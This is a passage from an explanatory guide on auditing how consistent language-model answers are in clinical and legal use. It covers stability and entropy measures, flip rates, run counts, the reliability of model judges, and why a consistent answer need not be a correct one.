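Control versions should be subtle. Thomas and Thomas made false versions of their theorems by dropping a condition or moving a boundary by one. Models judged about 93% of these correctly, compared with about 98% of blatant negations. In a non-compete case, a lawyer might change only the employee's job, from sales manager to receptionist.

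### Measuring the spread of verdicts

Stability, the share of runs that return the most common verdict, is the easiest measure to explain. If verdict $v$ appears $n_v$ times in $n$ runs, then

$$\text{stability} = \frac{\max_v n_v}{n}.$$

It ignores how the remaining runs divide. Entropy takes account of every verdict. With $p_v = n_v/n$,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v,$$

where verdicts that never appear contribute nothing. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and, with three possible verdicts, reaches a maximum of 1.58 when they split evenly. The table shows both measures for 20 runs.

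| Admit | Observe | Discharge | Stability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 19 | 0 | 1 | 95% | 0.29 |
| 14 | 6 | 0 | 70% | 0.88 |
| 14 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 1.18 |
| 7 | 7 | 6 | 35% | 1.58 |

Neither measure reflects what the verdicts mean. Fourteen runs for admission and six for discharge would score the same as the third row, though the patient would be in more danger. The audit should therefore always report the counts too.

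Free-text answers need an extra step, because 20 replies that all recommend admission in different words would otherwise count as 20 different answers. Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning, often by putting two together if each implies the other, and then applies the same formula to the groups. Twenty differently worded replies have an entropy of $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ before grouping. If 14 recommend admission and 6 recommend discharge, grouping lowers the entropy to 0.88.

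The result depends on how similar answers must be to be grouped together. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, grouped written justifications by similarity of meaning and needed a very strict threshold, because the software otherwise treated "155" and "156" as nearly the same. A looser threshold might also group answers that give different doses of a drug. For lists, such as which tests to order, the overlap measure in the audit by Pu and colleagues is more suitable. Three runs through one service give three pairs to compare, and three runs through each of two services give nine pairs between the services.

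The flip rate compares verdicts across wordings. If $v_i$ is the usual verdict on the original version of case $i$, and $v_i'$ is the usual verdict on a reworded version, then over $N$ cases

$$F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[v_i \neq v_i'],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the verdicts differ and 0 if they don't. Six changed verdicts in 40 cases give a flip rate of 15%.

Counting a case as flipped when any one rewording changes it can raise this figure considerably. If each of six rewordings independently had a 5% chance of flipping a case, 26% of cases ($1 - 0.95^6$) would flip at least once. Requiring every version to be correct compounds mistakes in a similar way, which makes weaker models look especially inconsistent. Thomas and Thomas therefore also compared models on the 43 theorems that every model got right in the original wording. DeepSeek V3 answered at least one sound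 rewording incorrectly on 4.7% of these theorems, compared with 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

Agreement also depends on how many verdicts are possible, since two coin tosses agree half the time. If $C$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance,

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{C - c}{1 - c}.$$

With a baseline of 1/2, raw agreement of 0.8 on a two-way choice becomes $(0.8 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.6$. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses this formula to compare tests of different formats. For questions with five options, the baseline is 1/5, so the same raw agreement becomes 0.75.

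Choosing $c$ is harder when one verdict dominates. Suppose a model judges 100 cases twice, returns "admit" both times on 92, and switches verdicts on the other 8, four in each direction. Cohen's kappa, a common version of the correction, estimates chance agreement from how often each verdict appears. Since 96% of the verdicts are "admit", the estimate is $0.96^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.923$, slightly above the observed agreement of 0.92, so kappa is just below zero. Shergadwala prefers Gwet's AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.91 for the same data.

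The two scores measure different things. AC1 reflects how rarely the model changes its verdict, but the cases provide no evidence that the model can reliably identify patients who should go home. Adding cases that call for discharge would help more than choosing a better statistic.

### How many runs and how many cases

If a verdict has probability $q$ on each run, $n$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-q)^n$. A hospital that runs a chest-pain case 20 times will therefore miss a 5% chance of "discharge" in $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, of such audits. In the other direction, if $n$ runs produce no flip, the highest true rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

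$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs | Chance of missing a verdict with a 5% rate | Highest rate compatible with no flips |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 14% |
| 60 | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

Twenty runs also give only a rough estimate of a split. If 14 of them favour one party, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 48% to 85%, so the true split might be even. *A validity-guided workflow* suggests setting a target precision and continuing until the interval is narrow enough. If the rate is around 70%, estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 runs.

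More runs on the same cases do little to improve an estimate of the average across all cases. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates the variance due to the choice of questions from the variance due to sampling. With $N$ cases and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{cases}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

Suppose a hospital can run its tool 800 times to estimate how often it recommends admission, with $V_{\text{cases}}$ at 0.15 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ at 0.06. Running 40 cases 20 times each gives a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. Running 160 cases 5 times each reduces it to 3.2, but five runs are too few to judge the stability of any one case. A practical compromise is to run many cases a few times, then do many more runs on the cases whose verdicts differed and on a random sample of those that looked stable.

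The number of runs an audit needs depends on its purpose. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes an audit of how many brands models name when people ask for recommendations. In one part of the audit, differences between combinations of model and question accounted for 83.8% of the variance, and differences between repeated runs accounted for the other 16.2%. The reliability of an average over $n$ runs is then $0.838/(0.838 + 0.162/n)$, which is 0.84 for one run and 0.96 for five. One run was therefore enough to tell most of the combinations apart, but an audit needs at least two runs to detect whether answers change when a question is repeated.

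### Separating wording from chance

Suppose a law firm asks whether a clause is enforceable in five equivalent wordings, and runs each 20 times.

| Wording | "Yes" in 20 runs | Usual verdict | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | Yes | 90% |
| 2 | 16 | Yes | 80% |
| 3 | 18 | Yes | 90% |
| 4 | 4 | No | 80% |
| 5 | 17 | Yes | 85% |

Stability alone would not single out the fourth wording, which is as stable as the second but for the opposite verdict. The overall rate of "yes" is 73 in 100, so the total variance is $0.73 \times 0.27 = 0.1971$. It divides into a part between the wordings and a part between runs of the same wording. With $p_j$ as the rate for wording $j$ and $\bar p$ as the overall rate,

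$$\underbrace{\bar p(1-\bar p)}_{0.1971} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2}_{0.0716} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}_{0.1255}.$$

About 36% of the variance therefore lies between the wordings. This estimate is slightly too high, because five sets of 20 runs would differ a little even if the wording had no effect. Correcting for that sampling error lowers the share to about 33%.

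Nearly all of the variation due to wording comes from the fourth wording. Without it, wording's share of the variation drops to 1.4%, which is less than chance alone would typically produce. The firm would therefore mislead readers if it reported that wording in general accounts for a third of the variation. The other four wordings behave alike, and the lawyers should reread the fourth to check whether it means the same thing as the others.

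With only one run of each wording, an audit cannot separate the effect of wording from random variation between runs. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of a model's variation in correctness to changes in the prompt, but they used one run per version, so they treat their estimates as upper limits on the effect of wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that 10% to 34% of the variance in models' outputs came from sampling. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that agreement across many runs of a single prompt shows only how reliable the model is on that prompt.

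*JudgeSense* uses a smaller design with four runs per item, two of each wording. It measures a model's agreement with itself across the two wordings, then subtracts its agreement with itself on an identical prompt. Two models that rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5 show why the subtraction matters.

| | Same rating for the identical prompt | Same rating for the reworded prompt | Difference |
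|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 66.8% | −33.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 67.0% | 61.6% | −5.4 points |

Both models look unreliable in the middle column, but for different reasons. Llama always gave the same answer when the prompt was identical, so all of its inconsistency came from the wording. DeepSeek gave inconsistent answers on a third of the summaries even when nothing had changed. The small difference between its agreement on identical and reworded prompts isn't good evidence that it handles rewording well, because its agreement was already low. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang therefore do not interpret the difference when agreement on the identical prompt is below 90%. A hospital whose tool falls below that level should first address why its answers vary when the same prompt is repeated.

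Thomas and Thomas ran each item eight times. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed from right to wrong on 37.5% of the theorems it originally got right, and on 35.4% it did so in at least six of the eight runs of a rewording. Most of these changes were therefore reproducible effects of wording. Larger audits can estimate the effects of cases, wordings and runs in one statistical model. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) set out this approach for the US standards agency NIST in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*.

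### When a model reads the answers

Forty cases, five wordings and 20 runs produce 4,000 answers, more than most firms could pay lawyers to read. The auditor can instruct the tool to end each answer with a verdict from the list, which a simple program can extract. But this changes the prompt, and may produce a definite verdict where the tool's answer would otherwise have been that the question is close. The alternative is to leave the prompt unchanged and use a language model to identify the verdict in each answer.

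A model judge's errors can look like instability in the tool. Suppose the tool always recommends admission, but the judge misreads 3% of the answers as recommending discharge. Two runs of the same case will then seem to conflict 2 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 5.8% of the time, and 46% of cases run 20 times will show at least one false flip.

Judges can also be inconsistent. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, had four models choose the better of two answers in English, in Chinese and in a mixture of both. Between 10.7% and 14.4% of their choices changed with the language. Some translations may have altered the answers, but the range was still 9.1% to 13.8% after Yin removed the 19 items (out of 419) that a mechanical check had flagged.

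Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, instead swapped the order of the two answers shown to the model judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both now old, did not keep the same preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. Human judges were inconsistent on about a third of the pairs in complex tasks, so replacing the model with a person would not necessarily solve the problem. An audit can avoid much of this problem by asking the judge only which verdict an answer gives, not which of two answers is better.

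A model used as a judge may give different reasons for the same verdict. Shergadwala had models check whether text written by human-resources software followed instructions, such as a limit on length. Their yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time across repeated runs, but for some instructions that required counting, only about 19% of the runs gave the most common justification. The strict grouping exaggerates the inconsistency, because it treats counts of 155 and 156 words as different justifications even though both correctly show that the text is under 200 words. Still, a judge that can't reproduce a word count shouldn't be used to count words, and Shergadwala recommends using ordinary code for anything it can verify.

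Replacing the judge with a newer version can ruin an audit without any visible error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three models score research proposals. After an update from version 3.1 to 3.2, Mistral Small gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific rationale for each one, so someone who read only the rationales would have missed the problem. The update did not have this effect when the model reviewed computer code, so a judge that works in one field needs a new check in another.

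Zhang and Yang propose making about 200 test calls to a new judge before relying on its scores. If the judge no longer distinguishes good items from bad, the auditor does not use it. If it ranks items differently from the old judge, the auditor rescores the old items. If it is only harsher or more lenient throughout, the auditor recalibrates the scale. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds after seeing some of their data, but the rule then gave the matching diagnosis for two later pairs of models.

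A hospital could do something similar by having clinicians label 200 answers that cover every verdict, then comparing the judge's readings with theirs. If the judge made no errors on a random sample of that size, its true error rate could still be about 1.5%. Clinicians should also read some answers that the judge could not classify. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, GPT-5 Pro marked 37 of 200 outputs as failing to follow instructions, but researchers reread ten of the rejected outputs and found that all ten were fine.

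An audit should count refusals and unreadable answers separately because they can be common. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet refused about 25% of requests on one task and gave unreadable output for another 22%. Dropping those answers would have made the rest look like the model's normal behaviour.

### Deciding what result blocks use

Auditors should set the maximum acceptable flip rate before they see the results, because almost any rate can seem tolerable to people who have already bought the tool. It is easy to set limits too late. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang fixed their main measure before the full experiment but added several thresholds about 70 minutes after committing the first model's results, so they don't present those thresholds as pre-registered.

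A limit also has to allow for uncertainty. In *RISED*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) designed checks for clinical prediction models, which calculate risks from patient data. Each check passes, fails or is inconclusive, depending on confidence intervals. The same approach would suit a language model. If the hospital's limit is a flip rate of 10%, the tool passes when the whole confidence interval is below 10%, fails when the whole interval is above it, and otherwise needs testing on more cases.

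Six flips in 40 cases is a rate of 15%, with an interval from about 7% to 29%, so the result is inconclusive. With 24 flips in 160 cases, the rate is still 15%, but the interval is 10.3% to 21%, and the tool fails. These calculations treat each case as one observation. Counting five rewordings of each of 40 cases as 200 independent tests would make the interval too narrow.

Different kinds of flip usually need different limits. A hospital might tolerate some movement between "admit" and "observe" but block the tool if it ever answers "discharge" for a patient all its clinicians would admit. Suppose the hospital runs 40 randomly chosen cases of this kind 20 times each and never sees a discharge. The average rate of "discharge" across those 40 cases is then probably below 0.4%, but up to 7% of similar cases could still produce at least one discharge in 20 runs, because the audit sampled only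 40 of them. To lower that figure, the hospital would need to test new cases rather than rerun the same 40.

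## What a consistent answer does and does not show

A hospital's tool may pass its audit, recommending admission for one chest-pain patient in all 20 runs and under every equivalent wording, even if the patient does not need to be admitted.

If a model gives incompatible verdicts on two equivalent prompts, either at least one verdict is wrong, or the question is open and the model should not have presented either verdict as settled. An auditor can conclude this without knowing the right answer. But the auditor cannot conclude from matching verdicts that the model is right, because both may be wrong.

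A little algebra shows how lopsided the evidence is. Take a question with two possible verdicts, one of them right, and let $a$ be the model's chance of giving the right one on any run. Two independent runs are both right with probability $a^2$, both wrong with probability $(1-a)^2$, and otherwise conflict. In a conflict, the first answer is as likely to be the wrong one as the second, so a doctor who reads two opposite answers should give each a 50% chance, however accurate the model is on average. When the answers match, the chance that they are right is

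$$\frac{E[a^2]}{E[a^2] + E[(1-a)^2]},$$

where $E$ is the average over all the questions the doctor might ask. The table compares three models that are each right in 70% of runs overall.

| Where the errors fall | Two runs agree | Matching answers are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right in 70% of runs on every question | 58% | 84% |
| Right in 90% of runs on three quarters of questions, and in 10% on the rest | 82% | 74% |
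| Always right on 70% of questions, and always wrong on the rest | 100% | 70% |

People learn less from asking a model again the more stable it is. A conflicting answer lowers the doctor's confidence from 70% to 50%. A matching answer raises it to 84% at best, and not at all if the model is perfectly consistent.

### A study in which consistent models repeated more mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Marina Mancoridis and Zoë Hitzig report that more consistent models were more prone to certain medical mistakes. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 491 concepts (such as Bayes' rule or a heart attack) drawn from five sets of questions.

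In each of 12 tests, a model was asked to produce something with a specified property and then judge whether its output had that property. In one test, it had to give an example of a concept and then judge whether the example was valid. In another, it had to give a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete. A model was self-consistent if its judgement matched the original instruction, so the researchers needed no answer key.

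The medical mistakes came from *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025), in which one model played a patient and another a doctor. Gemini 2.5 Flash then picked out the doctor's mistakes and turned each one into a single question. Of 7,010 mistakes, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 3,390, and medical experts confirmed 215 from a sample of these. In one case, a patient's seizures had risen from about one a month to one or two a week. The model advised contacting a neurologist "today or tomorrow", but the experts wanted contact that day or a visit to an emergency department.

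Mancoridis and Hitzig compared self-consistency with the share of mistakes reproduced across pairs of models and medical concepts, controlling for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions. The coefficient on self-consistency was 1.116 (p = 0.036), so a one-standard-deviation rise (0.21) was associated with about 26% higher odds of reproducing a mistake ($e^{1.116 \times 0.21} \approx 1.26$).

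The analysis has 440 pairings, but the association comes almost entirely from differences between models. When the researchers compared concepts within the same model, the coefficient fell to 0.147 (p = 0.66). A model was no more error-prone on the concepts it applied most consistently. Since the clinical part left out Gemini 3 Pro, the result rests on about nine models, which differ in many other ways that could explain it.

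A tendency to say yes is one possible explanation for the association. In all four tests of reasoning, "yes" was the consistent answer, so a model that always said yes would have scored perfectly. Such a model might also accept an incomplete care plan too readily. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated self-consistency from this tendency. The association is also no longer significant without the test about incomplete reasoning (p = 0.24).

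The choice of mistakes may also have contributed. Proniakin and colleagues kept only mistakes that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had made, which makes those two models look worse than the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro later answered 20% of the confirmed questions correctly, against 53% for GPT-5.2, and also scored high on several self-consistency tests.

Finally, this kind of consistency is agreement between two roles, writing and judging, whereas a consistency audit measures whether verdicts are stable. Mancoridis and Hitzig reran 200 of their tests five times each, and on average 92.3% of runs gave the usual result, but they didn't relate this stability to medical mistakes.

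Their study is a good reason not to choose between two models on a consistency score alone. It is much weaker evidence that making a model more consistent would make it more dangerous. The earlier finding that consistency and accuracy rose together among larger models is evidence against that.

### Perfect stability with wrong answers

Stability and correctness are easier to separate when the task has a known answer. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of gene statistics and asked them to pick the genes whose activity differed between two experimental conditions. A standard statistical program supplied the reference list. Each model did each task ten times. The scores below measure the overlap between two lists, from 0 (no genes in common) to 1 (identical).

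| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs compared with each other, borderline genes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Runs compared with the reference list, borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two wordings compared with each other, ranking task | 0.74 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

If both lists had 20 genes, a score of 0.14 means they shared about five. An audit that only repeated and reworded the prompts would have ranked Claude first, although Claude recovered none of the right genes. In another ranking test, Claude returned 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table, and invented names recurred from run to run.

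Claude also scored zero on the easiest task, listing every gene below a significance threshold, which suggests that it misread the table rather than weighed the evidence badly. Gemini's 0.08 is also hard to interpret, because one wording stressed statistical significance and the other stressed the size of the effect. Riasat used only one data set, so these figures can't show how often stable models are wrong, but they do show that a model can be perfectly stable and still fail completely.

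The same can happen when a model grades other models' answers. A judge that always picked the first of two answers would give the same verdict on every rerun, regardless of the answers' quality. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 model judges that chose the better of two answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, had the highest agreement with itself on reruns, at 0.992. It also favoured one position by about 69% to 31%, whereas an unbiased judge that saw every pair in both orders would have split its choices evenly.

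Norman and colleagues call this a paradox, but only two of the 16 judges with both measurements, Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash, combined such high reliability with a large position bias. Claude Opus 4.6 had almost no position bias. Swapping the two answers also exposes the problem, which is a reason to include changes of order among an audit's equivalent prompts, but it would miss a judge that preferred the same bad answer in either position.

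### When consistency becomes the target

A hospital that buys tools based on their consistency scores gives developers a reason to raise those scores, which they could do without making the tools more accurate.

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions. It is right in 80% of runs on 60 of them and in 30% of runs on the other 40, for an average accuracy of 60%. Two runs disagree on about 36 questions. The developer then trains the model to always give its most common answer to each question. It becomes right in every run on the first 60 questions and wrong in every run on the other 40. Accuracy is still 60%, but the runs no longer disagree, so a doctor who asks a question twice can't detect a problem by comparing the answers.

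A tool could also raise its score by ignoring the patient. One that recommended admission for everyone with chest pain would have a stability of 100% and a flip rate of zero. Almost all hospitals would notice that, but they could miss a milder version. If a developer trains a model on pairs of prompts that differ only in irrelevant details, and rewards it for giving the same verdict, the model may learn to give all small details less weight. It would then correctly ignore the taxi that brought the patient to hospital, but might also ignore a long flight the day before, which raises the risk of a blood clot.

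### Changing a fact that should matter

An audit's control versions, which change one decisive fact, can catch such a model. The table shows invented results for three tools.

| | Verdict changes after an irrelevant edit | Verdict changes after a decisive edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 2% | 4% |
| Tool B | 2% | 93% |
| Tool C | 30% | 93% |

An audit that reported only the first column would rate tools A and B equally. Tool A barely responds to the case, while tool C responds to the important facts and to much else.

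The direction of the change matters too. A tool that confused "admit" with "discharge" in every case would still keep or change its verdict whenever it should, so it would score perfectly in both columns. Professionals therefore have to write down in advance which verdict each version calls for, and the auditor should count a change as correct only if the tool changes to that verdict. This requires some cases with agreed answers, but they can be easy ones.

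Even when there is no agreed answer, an auditor can test for consistency by varying one fact in steps. A law firm might submit the same non-compete clause with terms of six months, one year, two years, five years and ten years. Lawyers may disagree about the longest term a court would enforce, but a longer term should never make the clause easier to enforce. If the model finds the clause enforceable more often at five years than at two, by more than chance would explain, its answers are inconsistent.

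*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* offers some evidence on how models handle relevant changes. Seven models rated how likely they would be to raise each of about a dozen topics, such as smoking or cancer screening, with two invented patients. When the time available fell from 40 minutes to five, the median number of topics rated likely fell from 11.5 to 4 for one patient and from 9 to 4 for the other. Physicians who had answered the same questions narrowed their choices similarly.

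*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* reports less reassuring results from two tests in which a model had to edit a multiple-choice question so that a different option became correct, then answer the edited question. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models in the medical part averaged 0.61 when the answer moved to a neighbouring option and 0.47 when it became "none of the above", compared with 0.94 at recognising their own examples of a concept. Some of these failures may be errors in editing rather than answering, since a botched edit leaves the old answer correct.

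### Professionals are inconsistent too

A doctor could fairly object that colleagues also disagree, and that nobody expects a human expert to pass such an audit. Psychologist Daniel Kahneman, decision researcher Olivier Sibony and legal scholar Cass Sunstein gathered the evidence for human inconsistency in their 2021 book *Noise*. They use "noise" for unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem, and "bias" for error that leans in one direction. Behavioral Scientist's *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'* illustrates both with criminal sentencing. The system is noisy if judges give anything from one month to seven years for the same crime, and biased if they consistently sentence a type of crime too harshly.

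For numerical judgements, the two add up exactly:

$$\text{average squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2.$$

Repeating and rewording prompts measures noise, the variation in a model's answers, but not bias, its average error. Suppose an insurer's underwriters set the right premium on average, with a standard deviation of $3,600, and a model always sets it $5,000 too high. The model has no noise, but its average squared error is nearly twice the underwriters' (25 million against 13 million).

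A noise audit measures how much professionals differ when they judge the same cases separately. Kahneman told Contagious, a marketing publication, that he had the idea while advising a large insurance company. Underwriters priced the same realistic cases, and executives predicted how far two underwriters picked at random would differ. The executives expected about 10%. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *our big problem noise*, 48 underwriters took part and the typical difference was 55%. Premiums of $9,500 and $16,700, for example, differ by about 55% of their average.

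*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that one insurer's claims adjusters differed by 43%. The insurer had expected 10%, which was also the median answer from 828 senior executives surveyed in various industries. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise* describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

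These differences don't cancel out, because a quote that is too low may lose the insurer money on the policy and one that is too high may lose the customer. Harvard Business Review's *Noise* opens with a real case similar to the two non-compete memos. A longtime customer of a financial firm accidentally sent the same application to two of the firm's offices, received very different quotes and took the business to a competitor.

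A model with some instability could still improve on current practice, but the comparison has to use the same kind of noise for both. In an interview with McKinsey, Kahneman distinguished noise between professionals from noise within one person who sees the same problem twice. The insurance figures measure the first kind, while running a model 20 times resembles the second. For a patient who could see any of several doctors, the useful comparison is between how often two doctors disagree when both use the tool and how often they disagree when neither does.

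### Less variation than physicians, and a shared blind spot

The preventive-care study comes close to directly comparing human and model variation. Its human data came from a 2017 survey of 137 primary-care physicians. The researchers told each model to answer as 137 different physicians, with a matching mix of ages, specialties and experience. They then measured the spread of ratings for each topic on the five-point scale.

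| Median standard deviation of ratings | Physicians | Models |
|---|---|---|
| First patient, 40-minute visit | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| First patient, five minutes for prevention | 1.39 | 0.55 |
| Second patient, 40-minute visit | 0.86 | 0.42 |
| Second patient, five minutes for prevention | 1.33 | 0.53 |

The models varied about half as much as the physicians, or less. This is partly due to the study's design, because a model that plays 137 physicians doesn't acquire their different training and patients. The study also doesn't show how much one physician would vary on a second attempt.

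Lower variation did not consistently mean better choices. In the short visits, physicians rated advice on diet, exercise or weight as likely in 38% of cases, and the models in only 8.8%. Earlier research had concluded that physicians gave such advice too little attention for the years of life it could add, and the models neglected it more uniformly. But four of the seven models beat the physicians on expected years of life gained per chosen topic in three of the four scenarios, and one model did so in the fourth. Measuring variation would not have revealed the neglect of lifestyle advice or the gain in expected years of life.

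### Agreement on one of two defensible readings

When experts have good reasons to differ, a consistent panel of models can hide a real disagreement. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and a panel of three models graded the same 15 essay answers to Thai bar-examination questions. All six graders used the same question, reference answer and official grading rules for each essay. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the models.

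Three answers account for nearly all of the gap. Each reached the right conclusion without citing the provision that decided the matter, and the grading rules don't specify how serious that omission is. One examiner considered the reasoning unusable and gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Without these three answers, agreement was 0.73 among the examiners and 0.79 among the models.

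Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the panel to 26 models. On the disputed answers, 22 scored in or near the majority's range, three scored between the two readings, and one came close to the strict examiner's scores on two answers but not the third. None reproduced the strict reading. The examiners' disagreement looks like noise to a candidate, whose grade depends on who marks the paper, but for the body that writes the rules it is a sign that the rules have a gap. A panel of models would have given little hint of that gap.

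The evidence for a missing minority view is weak, though, because it comes from three answers and one dissenting examiner, and nobody knows how many other examiners would share that strict reading. If only one in twenty would, a panel of 26 independent examiners would include no strict reader about 26% of the time ($0.95^{26}$). The researchers also counted any average of 5 or more as near the majority, and four of the 22 models averaged below 6, the lowest score that either majority examiner gave. Some models' scores may therefore reflect a compromise between the readings instead of either one.

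### Errors that many users share

Even if a model makes no more errors than the professionals who use it, its errors may do more damage because every user gets the same ones. Suppose doctors are wrong about 10% of patients with a certain symptom, and their errors are independent. If a patient sees two doctors, both will be wrong only 1% of the time. But if both doctors follow a model that is consistently wrong about a particular 10% of patients, both will be wrong about all of those patients, and a second opinion will catch none of the errors.

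The difference is starker for a single unusual kind of case. If 1,000 patients have the same unusual condition and their doctors err independently 10% of the time, about 100 patients get the wrong treatment. If the doctors all follow a perfectly consistent model instead, either all 1,000 patients get the wrong treatment or none do.

This argument is sound but incomplete, because human errors are not independent either. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and guidelines, and the physicians in the preventive-care study tended to neglect advice on diet and exercise. Using several models does not restore independence. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite research in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes, and the models in the appeals-court study agreed with each other far more often than with the courts.

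One advantage of shared errors is that a single correction can reach everyone. A hospital that learns its tool mishandles a type of chest pain can change the instructions or withdraw the tool that day, whereas retraining hundreds of doctors takes far longer. But someone has to discover the error first. When doctors judge independently, a patient's second doctor may disagree with the first and prompt both to look again. When every doctor relies on the same consistent model, evidence of the error has to come from outside the model, such as from a patient's later test results or a clinician who judged the case without the tool.

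## Checks a professional can make before relying on an answer

A doctor with a patient waiting cannot run a consistency audit, but she can ask the question again, reword it, try another model, break it into parts, write down her own view before reading the answer, or open the sources. Each check finds different errors.

### Repeating and rewording the question

To repeat a question properly, a professional pastes the identical text into a new conversation with stored memories switched off. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is a different test, because the model then works from its first answer and a hint that the user doubts it.

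Asking a model the same question again can reveal that its verdict depends on chance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues found that lay readers were more cautious when an answer contradicted itself, and a second run gives the reader another answer that may conflict with the first. If a model gives one of two possible verdicts in 70% of runs, three runs will include both verdicts 63% of the time, but if it gives that verdict in 95% of runs, all three will agree 86% of the time.

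Repeating the question cannot expose an error the model makes every time, and the result may not hold for the model's next version. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, researchers repeated their prompts about a patient with chest pain until August 2023, and ChatGPT's suggestions stayed the same in substance. In May 2024, a later version sometimes recommended an urgent stress test within two or three days instead of sending the patient to the emergency department.

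Rewording a question can reveal that the verdict depends on how the user asked it. A lawyer can list the parties in the opposite order, or ask about the same non-compete clause first as the employer's adviser and then as the employee's. If each side gets a favourable memo, the verdict depends on which side she said she was advising. Rewording takes longer than asking the same question again, because she has to check that she hasn't changed a relevant fact. If the verdicts conflict, she still has the arguments for both sides, which she would need anyway.

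### Four answers one way and two the other

In an invented example, a clinician is treating a 78-year-old man whose atrial fibrillation puts him at risk of stroke. He stopped his anticoagulant, or blood thinner, two weeks ago because of a bleeding ulcer. Restarting it would lower his risk of stroke but might make the ulcer bleed again. The clinician asks a model whether to restart it today or wait. She words the question in two equivalent ways and asks each version three times, using a new conversation each time. Four of the six answers recommend restarting and two recommend waiting.

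She can conclude that this is a close call for the model, however confident each answer sounds, but not that the model usually recommends restarting. An evenly divided model would produce a four-to-two split, in one direction or the other, 47% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate of "restart" runs from about 22% to 96%. She also can't attribute the split to the wording, even if both "wait" answers came from the same version, because that would happen by chance 40% of the time.

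If the model were right in 70% of runs on every question, a four-to-two majority would be right about 84% of the time, which is a reason to follow it. But a model can be wrong in most runs on a particular question, and the clinician doesn't know whether this is one of those questions.

*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) shows ten answers from GPT-4 to the same logic puzzle. Keira and Clarissa both have brothers; Keira is the oldest in her family and Clarissa the youngest in hers. Which of them has an elder brother? Eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who can't have one because she is the oldest. GPT-4 is old and a current model would probably solve the puzzle, but a majority vote fails in the same way on any question where the model leans towards the wrong answer. A majority vote also ignores that a stroke and a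 second bleed may not be equally harmful.

The clinician should instead look for the point on which the six answers differ. Suppose the four that recommend restarting assume that doctors sealed the ulcer, while the other two assume that they didn't. She left this out of her prompt, so she looks it up in the patient's record. If the answers agree on the facts and differ only in how they weigh a stroke against a bleed, running the prompt again won't settle the question, and she has to decide with the patient and perhaps a gastroenterologist.

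Reading six 400-word answers takes about ten minutes, which is too long for routine questions but reasonable for a serious decision that could go either way.

### Splitting a long task

A long memo contains several smaller conclusions, any of which may be unstable. In the 12,000-run legal study, models were more consistent on simpler versions of analysis and research tasks. A lawyer could therefore ask separately whether the employer has an interest worth protecting, whether a year is reasonable and whether the region is reasonable. Repeating each question would show her which of the model's answers change.

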